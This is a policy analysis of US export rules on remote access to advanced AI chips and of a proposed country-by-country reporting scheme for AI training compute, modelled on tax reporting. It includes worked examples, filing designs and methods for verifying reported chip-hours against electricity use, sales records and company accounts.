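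For years these rules covered only physical chips. A Chinese company couldn't import the most advanced American chips without a licence, but it could rent the same chips in a Malaysian data centre. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling access to computing power was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley.

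A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this exemption. The agency's press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gives the aim as preventing companies from using data centres in third countries to get around restrictions on chips. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's new official term for AI.)

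An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places, so a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese firm counts as Chinese. This test resembles the one in tax law, which is based on the group's ultimate parent rather than the local company.

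The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also covers chips already abroad. If a data centre later begins to supply significant computing to such a company, its owner or operator must get a licence. Data centres that were doing so before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

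### How much computing counts as significant

The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 16,000. The threshold then works out at

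12,000,000 / 16,000 = 750 H100 chips.

The H200, which has more memory but the same speed, gives the same result. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so roughly 330 of them are enough.

This is a low threshold for AI training. The developer in the opening example used 100,000 chips, more than 130 times as many. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would need over a year to reach the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the EU's special duties begin.

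TPP also measures only the speed of the chips a customer can use, not how long the customer uses them. A company that rents 1,000 H100s for a weekend exceeds the US threshold, while one that uses 700 of them for three years doesn't, even though the second company may do far more computing.

### Linked data centres

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole.

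Suppose a Chinese company rents 400 H100s in Thailand and another 400 in Malaysia. Each site provides 6.4 million TPP, which is below the threshold. If the sites are linked, the total is 12.8 million and the operator needs a licence. An operator therefore can't avoid the licence by splitting a large job between linked sites in different countries.

But the threshold applies to linked data centres, not to the customer's total. If the same company rented 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites, it would have 7,000 chips without crossing the threshold anywhere. A country-by-country report instead adds up everything the group has, whether or not the sites are connected.

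Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese and other affected customers. Some may do so for ordinary compliance reasons, but separating it could also keep them below the threshold, much as some multinationals seem to have kept their revenue just under the €750 million threshold for country-by-country reporting.

### What operators now have to find out

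To comply, chip exporters and data centres must investigate their customers, including whether people or companies in the listed countries own any part of them, directly or indirectly. Much of what they learn will stay in their own files. An operator that turns away a Chinese customer, or supplies one with only 200 chips, has no reason to apply for a licence, so BIS may never learn about that customer.

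The investigations could still make wider reporting cheaper, as the American law FATCA did for banks. An operator that has to trace each large customer's ultimate parent to check whether that parent is Chinese will also learn which customers are American, British or French. No current rule requires the operator to pass that information to those countries' governments.

The January 2026 rule on chip sales to China more directly requires applicants to identify remote users. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider applications to export the H200 and similar chips to China or Macau case by case, though they would normally have refused them before. The applicant must list the remote users that are in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent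 has its headquarters in one of those places.

The applicant must also describe how the data centre will check its customers and prevent unauthorised access. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before they leave the United States. A Chinese cloud company's list of remote users could include most of its customers, but an American developer that rented chips from the same company through an American subsidiary would not appear on it.

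### What the US government learns about American developers

Both rules are meant to reveal or prevent computing by foreign rivals. An American developer that trains a model abroad leaves a record only if its chips pass through a country where exports need a licence or a report.

One provision of the November rule comes closer to a report on a home country's own companies. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt, provided that whoever exports or transfers the chips meets certain reporting requirements. BIS should therefore learn about new chips that American companies receive in these five countries.

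Suppose the developer with 100,000 H100s splits them equally between Norway, Japan, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, and its own subsidiaries import the chips. The exporter reports the 25,000 chips sent to Malaysia. It needs a licence for the 25,000 sent to the Emirates, one of a group of countries for which the November rule restored an older licence requirement. Exports to Norway and Japan, both close allies, normally need neither a licence nor a report. US officials would therefore know about 50,000 of the 100,000 chips.

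Officials who knew about every chip delivery to Malaysia and the Emirates still wouldn't know how much computing the developer did with the chips. Over 100 days, 50,000 H100s perform 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 20% utilisation and 2.6 × 10²⁶ at 60%, so the officials couldn't tell whether the developer had passed 10²⁶ FLOP. If the developer rented the chips from a local company instead, the export records might name only that company.

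The government would have learned more under an earlier rule. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, offered large American cloud companies a general permission to build data centres abroad. In return, they would have had to keep at least half of their AI computing in the United States and no more than 7% in any single country outside a group of close allies. To comply, a company would have had to count its computing country by country. The Trump administration never enforced the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally repealed it.

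### Duties to report on training

Other laws and proposals deal with AI models or the developers that train them:

| Scheme | Who reports | What they report | Who receives it | Does it include the location of the computing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US proposal of 2024, never adopted | American companies | Large training runs and computing clusters | Commerce Department | Yes, for clusters |
| EU AI Act | The company that provides the model | Models that reach 10²⁵ FLOP | European Commission | No |
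| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Safety plans and serious incidents | The public and state officials | No |
| G7 reporting framework | Companies that volunteer | How they manage risks | OECD, which publishes the answers | No |

The US proposal came closest to a compute report. In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to collect information from companies that trained very large models or owned very large computing clusters, including the clusters' locations. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed detailed rules in September 2024. Each quarter, a company would have had to tell BIS if it was training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, had a cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second (about 100,000 H100s), or planned to do either within six months. BIS would then have sent the company a list of questions.

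The proposal covered American companies and their foreign branches, so moving a training run to a branch in Norway would not have avoided it. Foreign subsidiaries were less clearly covered, because the definition depended on where a company was organised. A branch is legally part of the American company, but a Norwegian subsidiary is a separate company under Norwegian law. Tax law avoids this problem by making the ultimate parent report for the whole group.

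President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, and BIS never adopted the rules. They had been in draft for only four months, so there is no evidence of how well companies would have complied.

Under EU rules already in force, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. The provider must also keep technical documentation of the computing, time and energy used in training, which the Commission can request. The rules cover training done outside the EU, but the AI Act's list of required documentation doesn't include the country where the computing took place.

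Most of the developers above the threshold are American or Chinese, so the Commission is a foreign regulator for them. An American company has to tell the Commission that its model has passed 10²⁵ FLOP, but no general federal law requires it to tell the US government.

California's law requires developers above its compute threshold to publish certain safety information and report serious incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties. The law doesn't require developers to report their training compute. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes a broadly similar approach.

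Congress may go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news site Transformer, reports that three major proposals were before Congress in early December 2026. None is law, but all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could test models and block dangerous ones. One, the SAFE AI Act, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could presumably ask about training in other countries.

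### The G7's voluntary reports

The OECD already collects reports from AI companies on a common form. In 2023 the G7 countries agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and in February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework to show how companies were following it. The questions cover, among other things, how participants identify risks, protect their systems and handle incidents. The OECD publishes the answers on its website.

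The framework gives companies in different countries one questionnaire, so they do not have to answer a separate one for each government. It otherwise has little in common with the OECD's tax standard. Companies may decline to take part, and they describe their practices in words instead of filing comparable figures. The questionnaire includes no question about how much computing they use in each country.

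Adding one would probably not work in the framework's current form. A developer might tell its home regulator in confidence that it has 25,000 chips in Malaysia, but it has good commercial and security reasons not to publish the figure. Country-by-country reports are confidential partly for the same reasons.

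## What would a country-by-country compute report contain, and who would file it?

Researchers have proposed several ways for governments to collect figures on AI computing confidentially. The proposals draw mostly on banking rules and nuclear inspections, although one resembles how governments exchange tax data.

### Published proposals

Most proposals rely on cloud companies, which already record, for billing, how many chips each customer uses and for how long. Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommended that the US government require these companies to keep records and report high-risk customers. It based this on the know-your-customer rules that banks follow to check who their clients are.

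Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) developed the idea in *Governing Through the Cloud* and considered how it would apply to foreign customers. If American cloud companies had to report European customers to Washington, this could conflict with European privacy law. The European Court of Justice has already overturned two agreements on sending personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest that cloud companies report to the government of the allied country where the customer is based. An American cloud company would report on a French developer to France, and the United States could accept this on condition that France shared some of the information.

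This is the closest published idea to the tax system, because the data goes to the customer's home government and governments exchange it. Heim and colleagues give the idea only a few sentences and call for more research. They model international coordination on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets anti-money-laundering standards. They also warn that some countries might attract AI companies with lax rules, as Ireland attracted multinationals with low corporate tax rates.

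Robert Trager, the director of an Oxford research programme, called for an international reporting regime covering both developers and cloud companies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Importance of AI international reporting regimes highlighted at key summits* (2024), he argued that it would help detect developers who spread training across providers and borders to avoid scrutiny. Cloud companies would report only metadata where possible to protect customers, and countries might need exceptions for national security.

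The same month, Behrens, Janků and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management*, proposed an International Compute Governance Consortium. Owners of large computing clusters in member states would report each cluster's location and capacity, who used it and for what to a global registry. One international body would hold all the data, whereas tax authorities each keep the reports they receive. Neither this proposal nor the account of Trager's remarks mentions tax.

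Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes rules modelled on nuclear treaties. Auditors of the largest data centres would receive detailed, anonymised reports on how much the chips are used. They could also send a coded challenge to random chips, and a late reply might mean that a chip was busy with an undeclared training run. Anonymising the reports would protect customers but make it hard for a home regulator to add up one developer's computing across several data centres.

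*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes beyond reporting by proposing that cloud companies log each customer's computing and refuse large amounts of it to anyone whose identity they have not verified.

The newest proposal, in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), is meant to enforce export controls. Twice a year, cloud companies would report each customer's total operations to the US export-control agency or to accredited auditors. If they couldn't measure utilisation, they could assume a standard figure or estimate the operations from electricity use. Because customers could spread their work among several providers, Avellar and Grunewald also want the providers to share information, as American banks do to detect fraud.

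*How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals, of which five include usage reports and seven include a registry of chip locations.

### Which companies would have to file

The tax-style design below is hypothetical. It combines the tax rules with parts of these proposals, and no government or researcher is known to have put it forward in this form.

The ultimate parent company would file one compute report for the whole group with its home regulator. As in tax law, the group would include every company whose results the parent must consolidate in its accounts. The OECD's model law also covers groups that would have to consolidate if their shares traded on a stock exchange, so under the same rule a developer couldn't avoid reporting by staying private.

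The €750 million revenue threshold used for tax reporting would work badly for computing. A supermarket chain may take in €20 billion a year and use almost no AI chips, while a new developer may spend billions of investors' money on computing before it sells anything. The threshold should depend on how much computing the group uses, regardless of who owns the chips.

A convenient unit is the H100-hour, meaning one hour's use of one H100 chip. Faster chips would count in proportion to their total processing performance, so an hour on a B200 would count as 2.25 H100-hours. The unit is convenient because operators already bill by the hour and nobody has to estimate utilisation to tell whether a group must file.

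This unit also avoids arguments about which work counts as AI, because a rule based on hours counts all work on an AI chip. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026), a study of possible taxes on the industry, asks whether the electricity for a search engine is AI-related if the results later help to train a model.

Suppose the threshold is 5 million H100-hours a year, or about 570 chips running continuously. A group below it could reach 10²⁵ FLOP within the year only if its utilisation exceeded 56%, which is near the top of the typical range. Some groups would probably stay just under the threshold, but the regulator would lose little, because a group at that level is far below 10²⁶ FLOP.

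The tax rule uses the previous year's revenue, so companies know in advance whether they must file. AI developers can increase their computing tenfold in a year, so a similar rule for computing would miss the first year of rapid growth. A group should therefore file if it passed the threshold in either the current year or the previous one.

### What the group would report

The main table would have a row for each country, with these fields:

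- chip-hours by type of chip, divided into training, answering users, and research and testing
- the number of operations used in training
- the largest number of chips in use at once
- the operator, and whether the group owns or rents the chips

The largest number of chips used at once matters because a developer could move its computing from one country to another. It could run all 100,000 chips in Norway for 25 days, then rent the same number in Japan, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates for 25 days each. No country would host more than 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but 100,000 chips at one site would stand out. Heim and colleagues recommend recording both the total amount of computing and its rate for this reason.

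A second table would list the group's companies and the sites they use. For each company, it would give the registration number and any other name the company uses to sign cloud contracts, so that officials can match the company to an operator's records. For each site, it would give the location, the operator, the number of chips and the dates of use.

The group would explain its calculations in a set of notes. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends an itemised account that describes each activity, shows how the developer calculated its compute, and justifies estimates and exemptions. The notes would also list every training run above 10²⁵ FLOP, so that a regulator could tell one run of 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP from ten runs a tenth that size.

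### A completed report

Take the American developer that splits its training run equally between Norway, Japan, Malaysia and the Emirates. Training begins on 1 February 2027 and ends on 11 May, 100 days later. Each country hosts 25,000 H100s, which makes 60 million chip-hours. The developer keeps using its own chips in Japan after the run, and it answers some users' questions from a data centre at home. The main table for 2027 might look like this:

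| Country | Training (million chip-hours) | Answering users (million) | Research and testing (million) | Training operations (FLOP) | Most chips at once | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0 | 70 | 10 | 0 | 10,000 | Own subsidiary; chips owned |
| Norway | 60 | 0 | 0 | 8.6 × 10²⁵ | 25,000 | Norwegian cloud company; rented |
| Japan | 60 | 120 | 0 | 8.6 × 10²⁵ | 25,000 | Own subsidiary; chips owned |
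| Malaysia | 60 | 0 | 0 | 8.6 × 10²⁵ | 25,000 | Cloud reseller; rented |
| Emirates | 60 | 0 | 0 | 8.6 × 10²⁵ | 25,000 | Joint venture; rented |
| Total | 240 | 190 | 10 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | | |

The group used 440 million chip-hours, 88 times the filing threshold. It used only 18% of them in the United States, and none of those for training. An American regulator that looked only at domestic data centres would conclude that the company served customers and did a little research.

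The number of operations depends on the developer's utilisation figure, which is 40% here. Officials could use the chip-hours, which don't depend on that figure, to recalculate the training total with a different assumption.

### What each government would see

How much the United States and the four host countries learn depends on who files and whether governments exchange the reports:

| | Training visible to the United States (FLOP) | Training visible to each host (FLOP) |
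|---|---|---|
| Developer files at home, no exchange | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | None |
| Developer files at home, full exchange | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 3.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Operators file in host countries, no exchange | None | 8.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Operators file in host countries, data sent to the United States | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 8.6 × 10²⁵ |

If the operators file, the United States depends on all four host countries to send it the data. If the Emirates refused, the total it could see would fall to 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and if three of the four refused, it would fall to 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. These refusals would not affect a report that the developer filed in the United States.

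Host governments benefit most when the developer files the report and the home regulator shares it. Norway would then learn that the 25,000 chips near Oslo were a quarter of a larger project, which the operator in Norway might not know.

Under the tax rules, each country where the group operates gets the complete report. If compute reports were shared the same way, Malaysia would learn where the developer's chips are in Norway and Japan, which is a risk because data centres can be military targets. It would be safer to send each host country only its own row and the group's totals, and to keep the list of sites with the home regulator. Norway would still learn that it hosted 8.6 × 10²⁵ of the group's 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

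### Fallback filing, exchange and permitted use

Local filing, the fallback in the tax system, would work less well for computing. A company that sells software in Norway often has a Norwegian subsidiary, but an American developer can rent Norwegian chips under a contract signed in California, which would leave Norway with no local member of the group to ask for a report.

The fallback for computing should therefore include the operator. If the parent's country had no reporting law, or collected reports but didn't share them, the host country could require any local subsidiary to file for the whole group. If there was no subsidiary, the operator would report the developer's use of the operator's chips. Norway would then learn about its quarter of the run, but not the rest.

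As in tax, the group could instead appoint another of its companies, such as its Japanese subsidiary, to file the full report.

Governments would need a new agreement to exchange compute reports, because the convention they use to exchange country-by-country tax reports covers only tax matters. They could reuse much of the OECD's text. Under the OECD agreement, a country can leave with 12 months' notice but must keep confidential what it has already received. That duty of confidentiality would matter for computing because a list of data centres stays useful to a rival long after a government leaves the agreement.

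The rules on how regulators may use these reports would have to differ from those in tax, where a report alone can't justify an adjustment. A compute report can show more directly whether a law applies. If a law applies above 10²⁶ FLOP and the developer reports a run of 3.5 × 10²⁶, the home regulator should be able to rely on that figure. If the developer reports 9 × 10²⁵ and officials doubt it, they should have to investigate before imposing a penalty.

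Host governments would need tighter limits. They could use the reports to assess security risks or plan electricity supply, but not to help local AI companies compete.

### Developer or operator

Neither the developer nor the operator knows everything that belongs in the report:

| Information | Developer | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | Knows from bills and its own records | Knows from billing records |
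| Purpose of the work | Knows | Can often infer from network traffic and power use |
| Operations | Can measure | Can measure or estimate |
| Other sites in the same run | Knows | Usually doesn't know |
| Customer's ultimate parent | Knows | Has to investigate |

Heim and colleagues think that cloud companies could probably distinguish large training runs from other work without reading a customer's code or data. Training needs heavy traffic between servers, for example. But methods change, and a customer could disguise its work by running it somewhat less efficiently. An honest developer can describe its own work far more easily than a cloud company can.

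A duty on developers also affects fewer companies. Belfield expects the international rules to concern the 5–10 largest companies, but those companies may rent from many operators around the world. Faivre and Cen warn that a tax on electricity or water use might push AI companies to do their computing abroad. A group report gives a developer little reason to move its computing, because an hour in Malaysia counts the same as an hour in Texas. If operators reported instead, a developer could avoid disclosure by renting in a country that didn't take part.

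Operator reports are meant to make it risky for the developer to omit, say, its 60 million chip-hours in Norway. They protect less well where the developer and operator share interests. Heim and colleagues point out that some leading developers run their own data centres or have close financial ties to their cloud providers, which gives both an incentive to collude on false reports. In the example, outside companies would report on Norway and Malaysia, but the developer owns the chips in Japan and half of the joint venture in the Emirates.

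If each operator reported only customers above a high threshold, a developer could easily hide a run by splitting it among several operators. Heim and colleagues argue that a new generation of models usually needs about ten times the computing of the last. If the threshold is just above today's models, hiding the next generation would therefore take more than ten providers. A smaller increase would take fewer, and in the example, four are enough to keep each share below 10²⁶ FLOP.

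A lower threshold would help. Avellar and Grunewald suggest one based on chip-hours per quarter but don't give a number. If operators had to report any customer that used more than a million H100-hours in a quarter, the developer would have to split its computing among at least 142 operators to stay unnoticed between January and March. Few companies could coordinate that many contracts, and much smaller customers would remain exempt.

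Privacy is another objection. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites an argument that know-your-customer rules for cloud companies conflict with privacy regulation. Heim and colleagues answer that laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation protect individuals and place fewer limits on data about companies. That is a good answer for customers that use a million chip-hours a quarter, since almost all of them will be companies. It doesn't cover confidentiality clauses in operators' contracts, which the reporting law would have to override.

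The best design would probably have the developer file the full report and each operator file only the customer's name, chip-hours and largest number of chips.

### Joint ventures and shared runs

Country-by-country tax reports follow companies' accounts, so they can miss a business that several companies share. Under OECD guidance, a joint venture isn't part of a parent's group if the parent's accounts show only the value of its stake. The joint venture in the Emirates could therefore be missing from both owners' reports. The compute report avoids this gap because the developer reports the 60 million chip-hours it used, whoever owns the data centre.

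The problem returns if the venture itself trains the model. If the developer and three partners each own a quarter of a company that does the whole run, none of them controls it, so all four could leave it out of their reports. In some cases, accounting rules let each owner include its share, and the OECD allows the same in tax reports. Each owner would then report 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would hide the run as well as splitting it among four countries would.

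Casper and colleagues solve a similar problem by treating companies in a formal partnership as a single developer. In a compute report, each of the four partners would list the full 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP under a shared reference number. Regulators could then see that the four entries referred to the same run and count it once.

Companies can also share work without a partnership. One could publish a half-trained model, and another could download it and continue training. Casper and colleagues would normally exclude the computing behind free public models, partly because the records are often poor. But they suggest that a developer count its own recent releases, for example those from the six months before it starts a new model. Otherwise, it could publish a half-trained model and restart its count from zero.

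A developer may also buy another company's model outputs as training data. It knows what it paid but often not how much computing the seller used. Casper and colleagues would let the developer make a reasonable estimate, and they recommend separate thresholds for cost and computing so that each covers cases the other misses. In the compute report, the seller would already have included the chip-hours under "answering users", so the buyer would only describe the purchase in its notes, to avoid counting the hours twice.

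### Resold computing

In Malaysia, the developer rents chips from a reseller, which leases them from the owner of the data centre. If the owner and the reseller both reported the same 60 million chip-hours, an official might think the country had hosted 120 million.

Only the company that deals with the final user should report the usage. The owner would report that it had leased 25,000 chips to the reseller, and the reseller would report the developer as its customer. Officials could trace the chips to the developer if both companies filed. If the reseller was in a country without a reporting law, the owner's report would identify only the reseller. The owner could require the reseller to disclose large customers as a condition of the lease. A 2024 US proposal would similarly have required foreign resellers of American cloud companies' services to identify their customers.

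The developer may also be a reseller. Its 25,000 chips in Japan could run for a combined 219 million hours a year, but it used only 180 million. If it rented 30 million of the remaining hours to a Japanese start-up, it would leave those hours out of its own total and report the start-up as a customer.

### Training and other uses

A report limited to training would be shorter and would match the thresholds in current laws. Training is also easier for an operator to observe. According to *Beyond Training*, training customers tend to be large and identifiable and to run long jobs, whereas answering users' questions involves huge numbers of small, often automated requests.

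But developers can easily exploit the boundary between training and other uses. A developer may run a finished model for weeks to generate training data for the next one, which can look just like answering users to an operator. If the report covered only training, the developer could leave this work out by labeling it as something else. In a report that covers all chip-hours, a wrong label changes the division between categories but not the total.

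A total for the whole group also helps account for the computing behind models trained on other models' outputs. Casper and colleagues note that the widely quoted $6 million budget for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, leaves out the computing used to train DeepSeek-R1, a more powerful model whose outputs helped train V3. A group's compute report would include the computing for both models, as long as it covered the periods when the company trained them.

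If the report includes users' requests, a competitor could learn a good deal about demand for the developer's products from the 190 million chip-hours in the example. The report could limit the damage by giving only chip-hours for these requests and leaving out operations and any information about individual users.

When a cloud company runs a developer's model and sells its own customers access to it, the cloud company would report the computing hours under the developer's name, and the developer would include them in its total. The cloud company wouldn't have to identify anyone who used the model.

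### A yearly report on a run of 100 days

If compute reports followed the tax deadlines, the developer would file its 2027 report by 31 December 2028, and the host countries would receive it by 31 March 2029. Annual reports could show how much of a country's AI computing was moving abroad, but a regulator that wanted to ask about a model before its release would need a faster way to get information.

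The tax rules on financial years would cause a further problem. They let a parent company use figures from each subsidiary's own financial year, as long as that year ended within the 12 months covered by the parent's report. If the developer had rented the Norwegian chips through a subsidiary whose year ended on 31 March, the 2027 report would include only 59 days of training in Norway, and the run's reported total would fall from 240 million to about 215 million chip-hours. All companies should use the same calendar periods instead.

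More frequent reports would help, though how much depends on the date on which training starts:

| Rule | When the home regulator first learns of the run | State of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly report, due after 12 months | 31 December 2028 | Over for almost 20 months |
| Yearly report, due after 3 months | 31 March 2028 | Over for more than 10 months |
| Twice-yearly report, due after 30 days | 30 July 2027 | Over for 11 weeks |
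| Quarterly report, due after 30 days | 30 April 2027 | 11 days left |
| Notice 30 days before training | 2 January 2027 | Not yet started |

The first quarterly report would show about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, already twice the 10²⁶ threshold, but the regulator would have only 11 days to ask questions before training ended. If the same run had started on 1 April, it would have ended on 9 July, three weeks before the first report that included it. A 100-day run that starts in the first three weeks of a quarter is over before the regulator hears of it. With twice-yearly reports, the same is true of runs that start in the first 16 weeks of each half-year.

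Quarterly reports would cost more to prepare than annual ones, but operators already collect most of the figures for billing. The developer could file only the main table each quarter and leave the notes and the full list of companies for the end of the year. Quarterly filing would give regulators several chances a year to notice a missing site.

Only advance notice reliably reaches the regulator before training starts. Belfield, who proposes such notices, points out that frontier runs take a lot of planning anyway. In this design, the developer would notify its home regulator 30 days before any run it expected to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. The notice would give the planned dates, countries and number of chips, and the developer would update it if the plan changed substantially.

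A notice contains forecasts, so it can't replace the later reports. The developer might stop the run after two weeks or extend it by a month. It might also start a run planned for 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, find that the model is still improving, and continue past the threshold. It should then have to notify the regulator as soon as it decides to continue. Many small jobs that add up to a large total could still go unannounced until they appear in the quarterly figures.

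Companies would probably resist advance notice more than any other part of the design. It would reveal their plans to officials months before a product launch, and a leak could be expensive. Belfield also says notification could lead to compulsory risk assessments and eventually to approval of individual runs. A government that wanted only disclosure could state in law that training may begin on the planned date even if the regulator has not replied.

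## How could a regulator check the figures in a compute report?

A compute report is of little use if the developer can falsify the figures at little risk. Tax authorities face the same problem with every return, and they rely on several checks.

When the invented software group pays its €200 million royalty from country A to country B, the subsidiary in A records an expense and its sister company in B records income, so a false figure in one set of books won't match the other. Outside auditors compare the accounts with contracts and bank statements, and the bank has its own record of the payment. Tax officials can ask for all of this during an audit and can fine a company that has lied.

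The country-by-country report is harder to check than most tax documents because the multinational group compiles it alone, and the totals don't have to match the group's published accounts.

### Income that someone else reports

The clearest evidence that third-party reports matter comes from a Danish experiment described in *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011). The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers and did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

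The audits found almost no evasion on income that employers, banks or others had also reported to the authority. The evasion rate was roughly 40% on income that only the taxpayer reported. The audits and letters led people to declare more self-reported income but had no effect on income reported by third parties, almost all of which they had already declared.

The experiment randomly assigned audits and letters, but not third-party reports. A builder who takes cash may differ from a salaried teacher in other ways, so some of the gap could reflect who earns each kind of income.

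American figures follow the same pattern. The IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024) gives the share of individuals' income that taxpayers misreport:

| Who else tells the tax authority about the income? | Share misreported |
|---|---|
| The payer reports it and withholds tax (wages, for example) | 1% |
| The payer or another third party reports it, without withholding | 6% |
| Almost nobody (sole traders, farms, rents) | 55% |

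The IRS projects that Americans understated their individual income tax by $381 billion for 2022, including $179 billion on income in the last row. The percentages come from audits of returns for 2014–2016, adjusted for income the auditors probably missed. For the projections, the IRS assumes that people's behaviour hasn't changed since. These are still the latest figures because the IRS has delayed an update due in autumn 2025, according to Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*.

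These rates do not apply directly to AI developers. Both sources cover individuals, and the IRS acknowledges it lacks the data to measure corporate noncompliance fully. Both also cover reporting within one country, and Danes evaded far more tax on income reported by foreign banks than on income reported at home. Reports from operators abroad would probably make developers report their compute more honestly, but by less than the drop from 55% to 6% suggests.

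Withholding reduces misreporting further because the employer deducts the tax before the worker receives the wage. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a rough equivalent for computing, in which a developer notifies its government before training a highly capable model and the cloud company confirms the notice before providing the chips. A developer couldn't rent chips for an unannounced training run from any company that followed the rule. But this is closer to a licence than to a reporting duty, because a missing notice would stop the training.

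### Four records to compare with the report

Several records that could serve as a check on a compute report already exist, mostly because companies need them for billing or accounting:

| Record | What it can reveal | What it leaves open | Who holds it if the site is abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's usage data | Chip-hours that the developer left out | Usually the purpose of the work | The operator, and the host government if it collects the data |
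| Chip sales and exports | How many chips a site could contain | How much anyone used them, and who did | The chip company and the exporting country |
| Electricity use | Whether the chips were working | Which customer used them, and for what | The local power company and the operator |
| Company accounts | Spending on chips and rented computing | Where the computing took place | The parent company, at home |

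The operator's data is the closest counterpart to a bank's report. In the four-country example, the developer reports 60 million chip-hours in Norway, and the Norwegian operator's figure should be about the same. A small difference may have an innocent explanation. If the developer reserved 25,000 chips for 105 days but spent the first five setting them up, the operator might report 63 million hours. The reporting rules would have to specify whether reserved but idle chips count.

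Operators log energy use as well as chip-hours. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) judge that regulators could probably detect a run split between accounts or providers if the providers recorded and pooled such data.

A regulator could use chip sales records to set an upper limit on the computing a company reports. A site with 25,000 H100s can supply at most 219 million chip-hours in a year, so a higher figure must be wrong. The regulator would have few sellers to ask, because one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Most of the useful records are in the United States, so a French regulator, unlike an American one, would depend on American help. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that renting abroad can defeat checks that depend on tracing shipments. For a site in Norway, for example, the records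 might name only the operator and not the company renting the chips.

Company accounts are the only one of the four that a home regulator can examine without help from abroad. Suppose rented H100s cost $2.50 an hour and the developer reports renting 180 million chip-hours in Norway, Malaysia and the Emirates. Its accounts should show about $450 million in rent. If they show $600 million, the developer may have rented another 60 million chip-hours somewhere, or it may have paid $3.33 an hour. Officials would have to see the invoices to find out which, because published accounts rarely give that much detail.

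The same payments should appear as revenue in the operator's accounts, just as the royalty appears in the books of both A and B. The comparison is harder if the developer pays partly in shares, or if the cloud company also invests in the developer.

### A mismatch in Japan

The developer owns its data centre in Japan, so no outside operator reports on it. In 2027, the developer actually used 60 million chip-hours there for training and 120 million for answering users. Suppose it reports only the 120 million.

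Sales records show that the site has 25,000 H100s. The developer reports that they were idle 45% of the time. That is a lot for such expensive equipment, but a company might have bought more chips than it needed.

Officials can get firmer evidence from the site's electricity bill. A server with eight H100s has a rated maximum of 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 per chip. They could assume that the site draws 1.4 kilowatts for each working chip, including cooling, and 0.4 for each idle one.

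| | Hours, as reported (million) | Expected electricity (GWh) | Hours, in fact (million) | Actual electricity (GWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips working | 120 | 168 | 180 | 252 |
| Chips idle | 99 | 40 | 39 | 16 |
| Total | 219 | 208 | 219 | 268 |

The site used 60 gigawatt-hours (GWh) more than the report implies. Each chip-hour of work instead of idleness adds one kilowatt-hour, so the gap corresponds to

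60 GWh / 1 kWh = 60 million chip-hours.

At 40% utilisation, that is enough for 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training.

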